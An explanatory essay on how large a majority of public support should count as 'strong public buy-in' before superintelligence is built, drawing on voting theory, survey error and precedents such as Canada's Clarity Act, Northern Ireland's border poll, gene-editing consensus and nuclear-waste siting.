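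*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) shows that a voting rule can offer any two, but not all three, of the properties people might want: a veto for minorities, equal treatment of both options, and a winner whenever one side has more votes. Simple majority rule gives minorities no veto, and an ordinary supermajority rule treats the options unequally. A symmetrical rule, which would require two thirds to build and two thirds to ban, often produces no winner. It would have produced none in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, where the larger side, the 64 percent who were not bought in, fell short of two thirds.

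Developers could have carried on while the matter stayed undecided. The political scientist Douglas Rae used abortion to show that leaving a matter undecided in effect decides it, since nobody could explain to a pregnant woman how the law had postponed its decision. Goodin and List suggest leaving undecided matters to lower levels of government, as the US Supreme Court did when it left physician-assisted suicide to the states. That would work badly for a technology whose risks cross borders, because one permissive state could expose all the others to them.

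So somebody has to choose a default and justify it. The default in the 2025 letter is prohibition, presumably because a country can lift a ban later, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason, although supporters of building could answer that deaths from diseases superintelligence might have cured are also irreversible. The letter doesn't specify how large a majority should be needed to impose the ban. If a bare majority could impose it but lifting it took two thirds, a ban passed by 51 percent of voters one year would stay in force the next even if 66 percent wanted to lift it.

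May's theorem covers only two options. Goodin and List's *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* proves that when there are more options and each voter casts one vote, the only rule that meets May's conditions is plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. In the 2025 survey, development only after proof of safety would have won with 34 percent, but it would be odd to call that strong support. The Venice Commission's *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, recommends requiring an absolute majority for a proposal to pass in a vote with several options.

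### Protecting the losers

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic economic account of voting thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If a group can act on only a few votes, its decisions will often harm people who disagree. That harm falls as the required share rises, and it disappears under unanimity, when everyone has a veto. But a higher threshold also means that reaching agreement takes more time and effort, because a proposal's backers have to win over more people and the last few can hold out for favours. The best threshold keeps the combined total of harm and effort as low as possible.

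Suppose the harm to losers is L(1 − q)² and the burden of deciding is Dq², where q is the required share of votes. Their sum is lowest at q = L/(L + D), so the best threshold is one half if L equals D, two thirds if L is twice D, and 90 percent if L is nine times D.

These curves are invented, and with other cost curves the model can have several optimal majorities, according to *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024). The model explains why higher stakes call for a higher threshold, but nobody can get a number from it without first measuring the costs.

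The model also fits surveys poorly. Respondents don't bargain, so a higher threshold adds almost nothing to the effort of reaching a decision, and applying the model literally would push the threshold towards unanimity. The main risk of a high threshold in a survey is rejecting something worth having.

In 1969 Rae and Michael Taylor gave a different defence of majority rule, showing that it gives each voter the best chance of being on the winning side if there are no factions, meaning any two voters are as likely to disagree as to agree. If five people each vote yes or no by flipping a coin, and three votes decide the matter, each person is on the winning side 69 percent of the time. If a yes needs four votes, this falls to 62.5 percent, because yes voters win only 31 percent of the time while no voters win 94 percent.

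This argument assumes that every defeat is equally bad. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, model voters who don't know in advance which side they will take or how much they will care. Majority rule is still best in many of the cases they consider, but when people's preferences are correlated, another rule can be better for everyone.

Other critics object that supermajority rules favor the status quo. The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that these rules protect only a minority that likes the status quo, and make change harder for a minority that suffers under it. Under majority rule, people who lose a vote can find new allies and reverse the decision later. Melissa Schwartzberg, who wrote a history of supermajority rules, objects that they give some citizens' judgments more weight than others'. She would rather slow majorities down, for example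 by making them wait and vote again.

Both sides of this debate appeal to equality. Ganghof argues that if democracy starts from treating people as equals, and people reasonably disagree about when to depart from that, majority rule is the default. Qvortrup and Trueblood, a political scientist and a public lawyer, argue that binding referendums on constitutional issues must require a supermajority to provide the equality that majority rule is supposed to deliver.

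McGann's argument is strong for ordinary laws but weaker for lifting this ban, because it relies on losers being able to reverse the decision. A country can vote again next year if it keeps the ban by mistake, but it may not get that chance after wrongly lifting it. Irreversibility therefore justifies a higher threshold for building superintelligence than for most decisions, but it doesn't justify a higher threshold for imposing the ban.

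### Guarding against wrongful approval

Supermajorities can also guard against mistakes. Goodin and List compare them to the standard of proof in criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a civil trial, one side's case only has to be more likely than not.

The relative costs of the two mistakes determine how sure the decision-makers should be. Let a be the cost of wrongful approval, b the cost of wrongful refusal, and P the probability that approval is right. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − P)a, and refusing has an expected cost of Pb. Approval is therefore better when

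P > a/(a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, P only has to exceed 50 percent. If wrongful approval is nine times as bad, P has to exceed 90 percent. People who think superintelligence could cause extinction will put the ratio much higher than people who expect it to save millions of lives a year, so the two groups will also disagree about the threshold.

P is a degree of confidence, not the share of people who vote yes, so a requirement to be 90 percent sure does not mean that 90 percent of voters must agree. To convert P into a vote share, we need a model of how much evidence each vote provides.

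List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, uses a model that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. There is a right answer, each voter finds it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and voters make their errors independently. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, the probability that a yes majority is right is

P = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ),

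where m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes.

The formula depends only on this absolute margin, not on the percentage or the number of voters, because each no vote cancels one yes vote. A vote of 10 to 2 on a jury is as reliable as a vote of 504 to 496 in an assembly of 1,000, since both have a margin of eight. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, both majorities have a 96 percent chance of being right.

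The table combines this model with the cost ratio, for voters who are right 51 percent of the time.

| Cost of wrongful approval compared with wrongful refusal | Probability P must exceed | Yes votes needed from 1,000 | Yes votes needed from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 501 | 500,001 |
| Twice as high | 67% | 509 | 500,009 |
| 9 times as high | 90% | 528 | 500,028 |
| 99 times as high | 99% | 558 | 500,058 |

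In a large electorate, even someone who thinks wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as wrongful rejection would have to accept a tiny majority. List concludes that people who want to define a special majority as a percentage usually need a reason other than reliability. He finds that the percentage alone indicates reliability only if voters' competence falls with group size according to one specific formula, and he leaves open whether any real group fits it. If voters did fit the formula, the majority would no longer become ever more likely to be right as the group grew.

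### When voters make the same mistakes

A majority of 116 in a million seems too small to settle whether to build superintelligence. The result depends on voters making their errors independently, but people read the same news and trust the same experts.

Suppose a million voters each follow one of 11 commentators with equal followings, and each commentator is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The vote then contains 11 pieces of evidence instead of a million. If seven commentators favour building, 64 percent of voters do too, and the probability that this majority is right is 77 percent. If nine commentators favour it, 82 percent of voters do, and the probability rises to 94 percent. In this example, a larger percentage does mean stronger evidence, because each extra voter only repeats a commentator's view.

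The commentators could also share an error. If there is a 10 percent chance that the available evidence misleads everyone, even a unanimous vote is only 90 percent likely to be right. Someone who needs to be 99 percent sure couldn't approve superintelligence based on a vote alone, however large the majority.

The letter partly avoids this difficulty by leaving the judgment of safety to scientists. The public mostly has to decide whether it wants the technology and accepts the remaining risk, and that question may have no independently correct answer. The cost ratio is therefore more useful for deciding how much agreement to require from scientists. The better argument for requiring a supermajority of the public is that it protects people who would have to live with an irreversible decision they opposed.

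### Where 64 percent comes from

One result does produce a specific percentage. When people choose among more than two options, majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three equal groups rank a ban, a single international project and development by private companies as follows:

- Group A: ban, project, companies
- Group B: project, companies, ban
- Group C: companies, ban, project

Two thirds of the people prefer the ban to the project, two thirds prefer the project to the companies, and two thirds prefer the companies to the ban. A threshold of two thirds wouldn't prevent this cycle. With four groups and four options, a cycle is possible even with a threshold of three quarters.

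Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, point out that without some limit on people's preferences, only unanimity rules out cycles. They show that a 64 percent majority is enough if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. Each person must have an ideal policy and prefer policies closer to it, and the ideal policies must be spread around a common centre without splitting into separate camps.

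In the simplest case, people's ideal policies fill a region evenly, and the region has no gaps or dents. The largest majority that any rival can win against the average ideal policy is then

1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ,

where n is the number of respects in which policies can differ, such as how fast to build and who should own the result. This is 50 percent when n is 1, 56 percent when n is 2, and 61 percent when n is 10. As n grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, so a 64 percent rule is always enough.

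This argument for the buy-in test is weaker than it may look, because a single yes-or-no vote has only two options and so cannot produce a cycle. The result becomes relevant if a government puts forward several plans in turn, since a high threshold would then stop it from endlessly replacing each plan with the next. But the condition on attitudes could fail if superintelligence becomes a partisan issue and the public divides into camps. The thresholds of 64 percent and two thirds are also not interchangeable, because the highest support that the 2025 survey could imply, 66 percent, would meet the first but not the second.

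### Quorums and people who stay at home

The thresholds so far have been shares of the votes cast. Legislators sometimes add a quorum to stop a small, enthusiastic group from deciding for everyone.

A turnout quorum gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose 45 percent of the electorate votes yes and 10 percent votes no, and the law requires a turnout of 50 percent. Turnout is 55 percent, so the proposal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout drops to 45 percent and the vote is void. In the Venice Commission's example, 5 percent of the electorate can defeat 48 percent in this way. The commission adds that the campaign is quieter when opponents drop out of it, which lowers turnout further, and that officials facing weak opposition are strongly tempted to falsify the turnout figure.

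An approval quorum removes the reason to boycott, because only yes votes count towards it. But this means that staying at home does as much as voting no to keep the quorum from being met. In 1979 Scotland voted on whether to have its own assembly, and the UK Parliament had required approval from 40 percent of the electorate. Yes won 51.6 percent of the vote, but turnout was about 64 percent, so only 33 percent of the electorate had voted yes, and Parliament repealed the law that would have created the assembly. At that turnout, supporters would have needed about 63 percent of the votes. The Venice Commission warns that in such cases the majority feels it has lost its victory without an adequate reason.

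In its 2006 referendum on leaving its union with Serbia, Montenegro required a supermajority of 55 percent of the votes cast and a turnout of at least half. Independence won 55.5 percent, only about 2,000 votes more than necessary. With 54 percent, Montenegro would have stayed in a union that most of its voters wanted to leave. Canada requires a "clear majority" before it will negotiate a province's secession, but has avoided setting a number.

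The Venice Commission generally advises against both turnout and approval quorums. It accepts an approval quorum or a supermajority only as an exception, for matters of fundamental constitutional significance such as secession or a basic change to the political system. Superintelligence isn't among its examples, but permission to build it could be harder to reverse than secession, so the exception seems to fit. A supermajority of the votes cast is better than an approval quorum because it doesn't rely on assumptions about what non-voters think.

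When a government sets the threshold matters as much as how high it is. The Venice Commission recommends that governments write referendum rules into law rather than create them for a particular vote, and that they wait at least a year before applying any change to the basic rules. A government that chose its threshold after seeing the polls on superintelligence would be ignoring that advice.

### Majorities in more than one place

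A double majority protects people who live in a particular region or country. Amending Australia's constitution, for example, takes a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62.2 percent of voters approved a plan to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time. That would have met a 60 percent supermajority requirement, but the plan failed because it won in only three states.

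Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons for constitutional amendments. In 2020 a proposal to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

The Venice Commission accepts double-majority rules in federal and regional states, particularly for changing a constitution. They make sense there because the states or cantons joined as units and kept some right to decide that way. Countries have at least as strong a claim to decide as units, so a double majority would suit an international test of support for superintelligence. Within one country, the case depends on whether the risks and benefits differ by region. Extinction would affect every US state alike, but data centres and job losses would affect some states more than others.

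### What carries over to surveys

A turnout quorum makes no sense for a survey, because the pollsters decide whom to contact. They should report how many people refused to take part, but refusals are better evidence about the survey than about opinions on superintelligence. Requiring at least half the respondents to express an opinion would bring back the boycott problem. If 45 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and the rest were unsure, the opponents could void the result by saying they were unsure too.

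An approval quorum is easy to apply to a survey. The organisers count yes answers as a share of all respondents, including those who aren't sure. But this makes a given percentage much harder to reach than the same percentage of votes cast in a referendum. If 60 percent of a representative sample says yes, that corresponds to about 60 percent of all adults. In a referendum with 70 percent turnout, a proposal would need 86 percent of the votes to get a yes from 60 percent of the electorate. Anyone who borrows a threshold from a referendum therefore has to say whether it is a share of votes cast or of the whole electorate. Some extra strictness is fair, since voting takes more effort than answering a survey question.

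Double majorities work in surveys if each region's sample is large enough. With 4,000 interviews divided equally among the 50 US states, each state would have 80 respondents and a margin of error of 11 points. Using a few large regions instead of states would work better.

The required majority shouldn't be set as an absolute margin. At 55 percent support, the margin is 100 people in a sample of 1,000 and 1,000 people in a sample of 10,000, so organisers could meet any fixed target by paying for more interviews.

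Comparing the harms of the two possible errors is more useful in a survey than in a vote on whether building superintelligence is wise, because the survey is meant to establish a fact, whether most people support building it. If wrongly declaring buy-in would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly denying it, the organisers should declare buy-in only when they are 99 percent sure that true support is above half. With a simple random sample of 1,000 people, and no reason beforehand to expect either result, they would need about 53.7 percent of respondents to support building it.

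That figure allows only for chance error in drawing the sample. The two 2023 polls on an AI pause were nine points apart. If a survey on superintelligence could overstate support by that much, the organisers would need about 63 percent to be sure of a real majority. So even someone who thinks half is enough in principle has a reason to set the threshold above 60 percent. The threshold could drop to 57 percent if the organisers tested several wordings, screened for guesses and got the possible overstatement down to three points.

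## How earlier tests of undefined public support were decided

A threshold of 57 or 63 percent is useful only if someone adopts it before the results are known. Several governments and an international summit of scientists have required clear or broad public support without giving a number. Their experience is the best evidence of how an undefined requirement for "strong public buy-in" would work.

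### A clear majority in Canada

In October 1995, Quebec held a referendum on whether to offer Canada a new economic and political partnership and then become sovereign. The proposal lost by about 54,000 votes, with 49.4 percent in favour. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave without Canada's agreement.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Reference* (1998) held that Quebec could not secede unilaterally, however large its majority, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority chose secession on a clear question. The court left it to "the political actors" to determine what a clear majority was.

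The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000), usually called the Clarity Act, has the House of Commons decide whether a province's referendum question on secession is clear. The House must decide within 30 days of the province publishing the question. The Act rules out questions that only seek a mandate to negotiate, as Quebec's first referendum did in 1980, and questions that obscure the choice by mentioning other arrangements with Canada.

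If the province later asks to negotiate, members decide whether a clear majority has expressed a clear will to leave. They must consider the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else they find relevant. They must also consider the views of other bodies, including the parties in the province's legislature, other provinces and representatives of Aboriginal peoples.

The Act doesn't weight these factors. Suppose one referendum produces 55 percent for secession with 60 percent turnout, and another produces 52 percent with 93 percent turnout. The first majority is larger, but it represents only 33 percent of eligible voters, compared with 48 percent for the second. The Commons could judge one, both or neither of these results to be clear.

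Quebec's legislature responded in 2000 with a law of its own. Under its main provisions, as quoted by the Quebec Superior Court (2018), only the people of Quebec, through their own institutions, can set conditions on how they choose their political status, and the option with a majority of the valid votes wins. The court upheld the law, CTV News reported. The two statutes can coexist on paper because Quebec's determines which option has won and the federal one determines when Ottawa will negotiate. If 52 percent voted to leave, Quebec could declare victory and Ottawa could still decline to negotiate.

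Before the Clarity Act passed, C.D. Howe Institute's *Federal Clarity Act reasonable and necessary but needs amending* (2000) supported the legislation but criticized it for not specifying which result would be a clear majority. C2C Journal's *Alberta Independence* (2026) objects more to who decides whether a majority is clear, arguing that the power given to the House of Commons would in practice lie largely with the prime minister's office. Quebec has 78 of the 343 seats in the Commons, so members from the rest of Canada could outvote its entire delegation.

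*Clarity and how to get it*, in Maclean's, argues against a fixed number. Independence would follow a difficult negotiation and need acceptance abroad, so a majority is clear if it could still look convincing after all that. This is a sensible account of what the majority is for, but nobody could tell on the night of the vote whether a result met that test.

No province has voted to leave since the Act passed, so the Commons has never had to judge a majority. Politicians still disagree about how large a majority would be needed. Morgan reports in *Alberta Fact Check* that Patricia Lattanzio, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, told the Commons on 8 May 2026 that the bar was 50 percent plus one. Prime Minister Mark Carney, her party's leader, later told members "It is not 50% plus one", according to Western Standard's *Carney says referendum threshold is not simply ‘50% plus one’*. Morgan advocates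 independence for western Canada, so he has a reason to make the Liberals look confused. The Act doesn't fully support either statement, because it allows the Commons to accept a bare majority but doesn't oblige it to.

Alberta's referendum of October 2026 avoided the problem of defining sufficient support. Voters chose between remaining in Canada and beginning a process that could lead to a later vote on independence. Western Standard's *Parti Québécois leader defends Alberta independence referendum, criticizes Carney's comments* quotes the premier, Danielle Smith, as saying that it was therefore "not a Clarity Act question". Arab News' *Alberta rejects a move toward independence from Canada* reports that 75 percent had chosen to remain, with results in from about four fifths of areas, so the margin was too wide for a definition to matter.

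A definition could matter more in Quebec. The pro-independence Parti Québécois won the provincial election that month and has promised a referendum once Donald Trump leaves office, according to CityNews' *Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to become Quebec’s next premier* (2026). Support for secession is only about 30 percent, according to The National Wales' *Quebec independence back on agenda after PQ election win* (2026), so there is still time to settle the rules. Policy Options' *Why Canada should amend the Clarity Act before a Quebec referendum* (2026) proposes five changes to the Act.

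### A likely majority in Northern Ireland

The Northern Ireland Act 1998 sets the result needed in a Northern Ireland vote on Irish unification, known as a border poll, but leaves the decision to hold one partly to judgment. Unification needs a simple majority of those voting, as well as approval in the Republic. Border polls must be at least seven years apart. Within that limit, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a UK minister, may call one at any time, and must do so if it "appears likely" that a majority would choose a united Ireland.

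The 1998 peace agreement contains the same test but doesn't explain how the minister should measure likely support, as the constitutional scholars Conor Kelly and David Kenny point out in *How would a Border poll on Irish unity get called* (The Irish Times, 2026). Raymond McCord, a victims' campaigner, asked the courts to make the minister publish criteria, but the High Court in Belfast rejected his case in 2018 and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2020. Kelly and Kenny write that the minister keeps political flexibility as a result. The agreement does require the UK government to act with "rigorous impartiality".

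A 2021 report by the Working Group on Unification Referendums, a group of academics, listed six kinds of evidence for judging support for Irish unification: votes in elections, seats won, opinion polls, qualitative research such as focus groups, a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly, and demographic data. These can disagree, as shown by figures from Kelly and Kenny, The Irish Times' *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (2026) and IrishCentral's *Irish border poll "off the table," new British Prime Minister says*.

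| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of polls over three years | 48% for the UK, 35% for a united Ireland, 17% unsure |
| Poll published in May 2026 on "a united Ireland in the EU" | 63% would vote in favour |
| Seats at the 2024 UK general election | Nationalists won half of the 18 seats |
| Votes at the same election | Unionists ahead, but neither side had a majority |

The polling average clearly fails the test. If everybody voted, unification would win only if more than 15 of the 17 percentage points of unsure people chose it. Yet a minister who relied only on the May poll would have to call a vote. That poll made EU membership part of the offer, which probably explains much of the 28-point gap, though its sample may have differed too. Kelly and Kenny think the conditions have clearly not been met.

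Prime Minister Andy Burnham called a border poll "off the table" in the summer of 2026, because he wanted to focus on the cost of living and thought referendums left lasting divisions. Chris Bryant, the Secretary of State, who has the power to call one, said it was not top of his list of priorities. Under the Act, none of these would be a reason to refuse a poll once a majority looked likely.

With support near 35 percent, their comments made no practical difference. If support approached half, however, a reluctant minister could keep asking for more evidence. The Irish prime minister also objects to a British minister making the decision, The Irish Times reports in *‘Unsatisfactory’ that British minister responsible for calling Irish unity poll, says Martin* (2026).

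### "Broad societal consensus" on gene editing

The closest parallel to the superintelligence letter comes from a summit on human gene editing that scientific academies from the US, the UK and China hosted in Washington in December 2015. The most contentious subject was heritable editing, which makes changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit.

The organising committee concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Like the 2025 letter, the committee set one scientific and one social condition, and it left the social one undefined. But it asked for consensus on a particular use, such as preventing one disease, while the letter asks for public approval of superintelligence as a whole.

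The requirement for consensus soon began to disappear. In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies proposed allowing trials for serious diseases under strict criteria, which included continuing public participation but not consensus.

At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui described twin girls born from embryos he had edited. The organisers condemned his work as irresponsible. But in the same statement they called for a path towards clinical trials and reduced the social part of their criteria to "attention to societal effects".

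In 2020, a commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow heritable editing. Dialogue is a much easier condition to meet than consensus, because organisers only have to hold it, whatever the participants conclude. The third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being and public debate important, but it didn't restore consensus as a condition.

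Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who had served on the 2015 committee, tried to define the phrase. In *Altered Inheritance* (2019), she described consensus as a process in which people with different values work towards a decision they can all live with, even if some would have preferred another. She distinguished this from both unanimity and majority rule.

That works in a committee, where members can state their objections and then agree to go along. In a country of millions, someone would have to find out whether the losing side accepted the decision. A survey could ask opponents whether they would regard a decision to build superintelligence as legitimate, and report their answers alongside the level of support. A proposal with 60 percent support would look different if most of the other 40 percent could accept it than if it outraged them.

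Baylis and 17 colleagues, including the geneticist Eric Lander, also called for a moratorium on heritable editing in the journal *Nature* in March 2019. Under their plan, a country could later allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted internationally for perhaps two years, evaluated the case openly and established broad societal consensus at home. The plan specified whose consensus counted, roughly how long to consult and who would determine whether consensus existed, none of which the superintelligence letter specifies. The plan didn't specify what share of the public had to agree.

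National laws still banned clinical use in most places. Baylis and other researchers found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The summit's phrase had not stopped him, and later committees could drop the wording without anyone having to claim that society agreed.

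### Willing hosts for nuclear waste

Governments looking for places to bury nuclear waste have had to decide how to determine whether local people support a site. Since 2018, UK policy has required a Test of Public Support in the community that would host an underground repository, before the developer seeks final permission to build. Local authorities decide when to hold the test, which could be a referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. The policy doesn't specify what percentage of people must be in favour.

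The compulsory test of public opinion followed a failed search for a nuclear waste site in Cumbria, in north-west England. A 2012 poll had found majority support in the borough of Copeland, home of the Sellafield nuclear site, but the county council ended the search in January 2013, even though two borough councils wanted to continue. The test prevents councils from consenting on residents' behalf, but they can still withdraw before it is held, as East Riding of Yorkshire did in 2024 and Lincolnshire did in 2025. No community had reached the test by the end of 2025, so nobody has yet had to decide how much support is enough.

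Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which nuclear companies fund, promised to build a waste repository only where the host communities were informed and willing. It asked for a "compelling demonstration of willingness" and let each community choose how to provide one.

In April 2024, 77 percent of the 640 people who voted in Ignace, a small Ontario township, were in favour, and the council agreed in July. That October, South Bruce, the other candidate, approved it with 51.2 percent of the vote, a margin of 78 votes. Turnout above 50 percent made the result binding. The organisation chose the site near Ignace in November, so it did not have to rely on South Bruce's narrow majority.

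The Ignace site also needed the agreement of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation whose territory includes the site. In November 2024 the nation agreed to let the process continue to detailed environmental and technical assessments, but it stressed that this was not approval of the repository. It also planned its own regulatory process. People might likewise consent to research on whether superintelligence can be controlled without consenting to building it, so a test of buy-in should specify which stage it covers.

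The process had weaknesses that no threshold would have fixed. Ignace had signed a hosting agreement worth about C$170 million over the life of the project, so its residents were voting on the money as well as the waste. The neighbouring Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the organisation had not accepted it as a host, although it regarded the site as part of its territory. Including Eagle Lake could have changed the outcome even if everyone else had voted the same way.

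### Whether to fix the number in advance

The argument for setting the threshold before a vote is that people who choose it afterwards know which side it will help. The Bloc Québécois, which wants independence for Quebec, insists that 50 percent plus one is enough, while the prime minister, who wants to keep Canada together, insists that it is not. After a close referendum, the House of Commons would rule on a dispute in which its majority had already taken a side.

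The fixed part of Northern Ireland's rule, the voting threshold, has held up better. Seamus Mallon, one of the peace agreement's negotiators, later suggested that unification should require consent from both communities. The Working Group was able to answer that a higher threshold would breach the agreement. Most of the remaining argument is about when to hold the vote. Nobody has tested the rule with a narrow win, but the losers would at least know that the threshold had been agreed long before the vote.

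But a fixed number prevents only this kind of manipulation. Organisers can still choose a favourable question, such as unification within the EU, or a favourable moment, as the Parti Québécois hopes to do by waiting for Trump to leave office. They can also leave out a community that might object. If a superintelligence test fixed only a 60 percent threshold, people would instead dispute the question, the timing and who was included.

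The 2015 gene-editing statement gives some support to leaving the number open, because a divided committee was able to endorse it, but the agreement didn't last. By 2019 Baylis was seeking a moratorium while others were planning a route to trials, and the condition they had agreed on was disappearing from official reports. Critics of the superintelligence letter worry that opponents could use its undefined condition to keep the ban forever. The gene-editing case suggests a different danger, that experts will keep the safety condition but replace public support with consultation. This is only one case, and the later committees had no duty to follow the summit's statement, but FLI's letter has no legal force either.

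The other argument for leaving the number open is that it allows judgment. Kelly and Kenny warn that criteria that look good now may not be useful in a few years, because misinformation could make polls less reliable or the party system could change. Whoever decides could also take account of fraud, a boycott or a badly drawn sample. But there is little evidence so far that they would use this discretion well. The Canadian Commons has never ruled on a majority, no Secretary of State has called a border poll under the 1998 Act, and no British community has taken the waste test.

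A better arrangement would fix the threshold and give a certifier limited discretion. The certifier could postpone a vote or survey, or annul one for published reasons such as fraud, but could not change the required majority after seeing the result. Northern Ireland similarly separates the timing of a vote from the rule for winning it, but under this arrangement the certifier should have no stake in the outcome.

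Setting a specific threshold for public support would still lose the letter some backing, because its signatories want different things. They might more easily agree on who should set the threshold and by what date, as long as that date came before any developer was ready to build superintelligence. That would keep the coalition together for a while without leaving the choice to whoever was in power when the first close result came in.

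## How strongly people care and how much it is on their minds

A support threshold fixed in advance would still give a mild yes the same weight as a passionate no. A plan could reach 60 percent support from people who barely care, while the other 40 percent see superintelligence as a threat to their children's lives.

### A lukewarm majority against an intense minority

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether a majority that slightly prefers one policy should prevail over a minority that strongly prefers another.

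Majority rule can leave a group worse off overall if 60 people each gain a little and 40 each lose a lot, which is one reason to listen to the minority. Another is that a minority with strong feelings is more likely to resist the decision afterwards. But strong feelings don't prove that someone has a good claim. In Dahl's day many white Southerners strongly supported racial segregation, and a rule that favoured intense minorities would have helped them keep it.

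Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so Dahl suggested judging intensity by what people do. He doubted that constitutional rules could account for intensity. The US Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states regardless of how strongly they feel.

The minority who feel strongly about superintelligence could be on either side. People with incurable diseases, for example, might want it far more than most opponents want to stop it. A test that gave special protection only to strong opponents would therefore need a justification, and the best one available is that building superintelligence may be irreversible.

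### Strong views that change few votes

Intensity is how strongly people hold an opinion, and salience is how much the issue is on their minds. Suppose a woman is certain that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but she expects it to be decades away and votes based on healthcare. Her opposition is intense, but the issue has low salience for her. Her neighbour has only a mild opinion about fuel taxes, but he thinks about them whenever he fills his car, and they affect his vote.

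Many American voters seem to resemble the woman. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, about 2 percent expected extinction and ranked AI highly, so roughly two thirds of those who ranked it highly had some other reason.

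Political scientists call the people who care about an issue its "issue public". Jon Krosnick argued in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990) that most people care deeply about only a few issues, usually because those issues affect their own interests, a group they identify with or their basic values. Their opinions on these issues are more stable than their other opinions and have more influence on how they vote.

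Issue publics help explain why popular measures can fail for decades. In polls, more than 80 percent of Americans typically support background checks on all gun buyers, but federal law doesn't require checks for most private sales. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook school, a bill to extend checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

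The Senate's rules were one cause, but senators also had little to fear from voting no. Suppose 90 percent of voters want wider checks and 2 percent of those supporters would change their vote over the issue, while 10 percent oppose them and 30 percent of those opponents would change theirs. A senator who backs the bill would gain the votes of 1.8 percent of all voters and lose the votes of 3 percent.

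Some of the support was also weaker than polls had suggested. In 2016, Maine's voters rejected wider background checks on gun sales, with 48 percent in favour, and Nevada's approved them by less than one percentage point. Support for building superintelligence could similarly shrink once a campaign began.

### Scales, open questions and votes

The simplest measure of intensity is a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48 percent were strongly opposed. About two thirds of the opponents felt strongly, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown. The weakness of a scale is that people can choose "strongly" without giving anything up.

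To measure what is on people's minds, the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name "the most important problem facing this country today" in their own words. A war or a rise in prices can push other problems out of the answers, so an issue that few people name may still matter to many. Fewer than half a percent named guns in July (Gallup, 2026), but 49 percent had called gun violence a very big problem in April when asked about it directly (Pew Research Center, *Appendix*, 2026).

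Researchers can also ask an open-ended question about threats. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked people to name three likely causes of human extinction. About 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9 percent of the public would mention AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change.

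When YouGov offered a list of threats in 2023, about 17 percent chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that without a list, people may not think of AI, or may worry that mentioning it would look silly. But a list doesn't raise every figure. Only 38 percent chose climate change from YouGov's list, perhaps because most people picked two threats rather than three.

The effect on votes is harder to measure. Pollsters can ask voters whether an issue influenced them, but someone who would have voted for the same party anyway can still call the issue crucial. A better method is to test whether views on the issue predict the vote among people of the same party, ideology and background. Even that doesn't prove that the views affected the vote, because voters sometimes adopt the views of a candidate they already like.

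### Buying votes with credits

In quadratic voting, each respondent gets a budget of credits to spend on a list of issues, and expressing a stronger view uses more credits. Casting v votes on one issue takes v² credits, so the first vote takes 1 credit, the second takes 3 more, and the seventh takes another 13.

Suppose 100 people each have 100 credits. Sixty mildly support building superintelligence, and each spends 4 credits to buy 2 votes. Forty strongly oppose it, and each spends 49 credits to buy 7 votes.

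| | People | Credits each | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 60 | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Opponents | 40 | 49 | 7 | 280 |

The opponents win by 160 votes, although they would have lost an ordinary vote by 20. They would have tied if they had cast 3 votes each to the supporters' 2, so a minority of 40 percent has to feel more than one and a half times as strongly as the majority to win. If every vote had cost one credit, the opponents would have had 49 votes each to the supporters' 4, and a few people with very strong feelings could have outvoted almost everyone else. Raising the price of each additional vote limits how much a few people can dominate in this way.

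It also gives people a reason to vote in proportion to how much they care. If uᵢ is the importance of issue i to a respondent, and B is the budget, the respondent gets the most value by casting

vᵢ = uᵢ √(B / Σuⱼ²)

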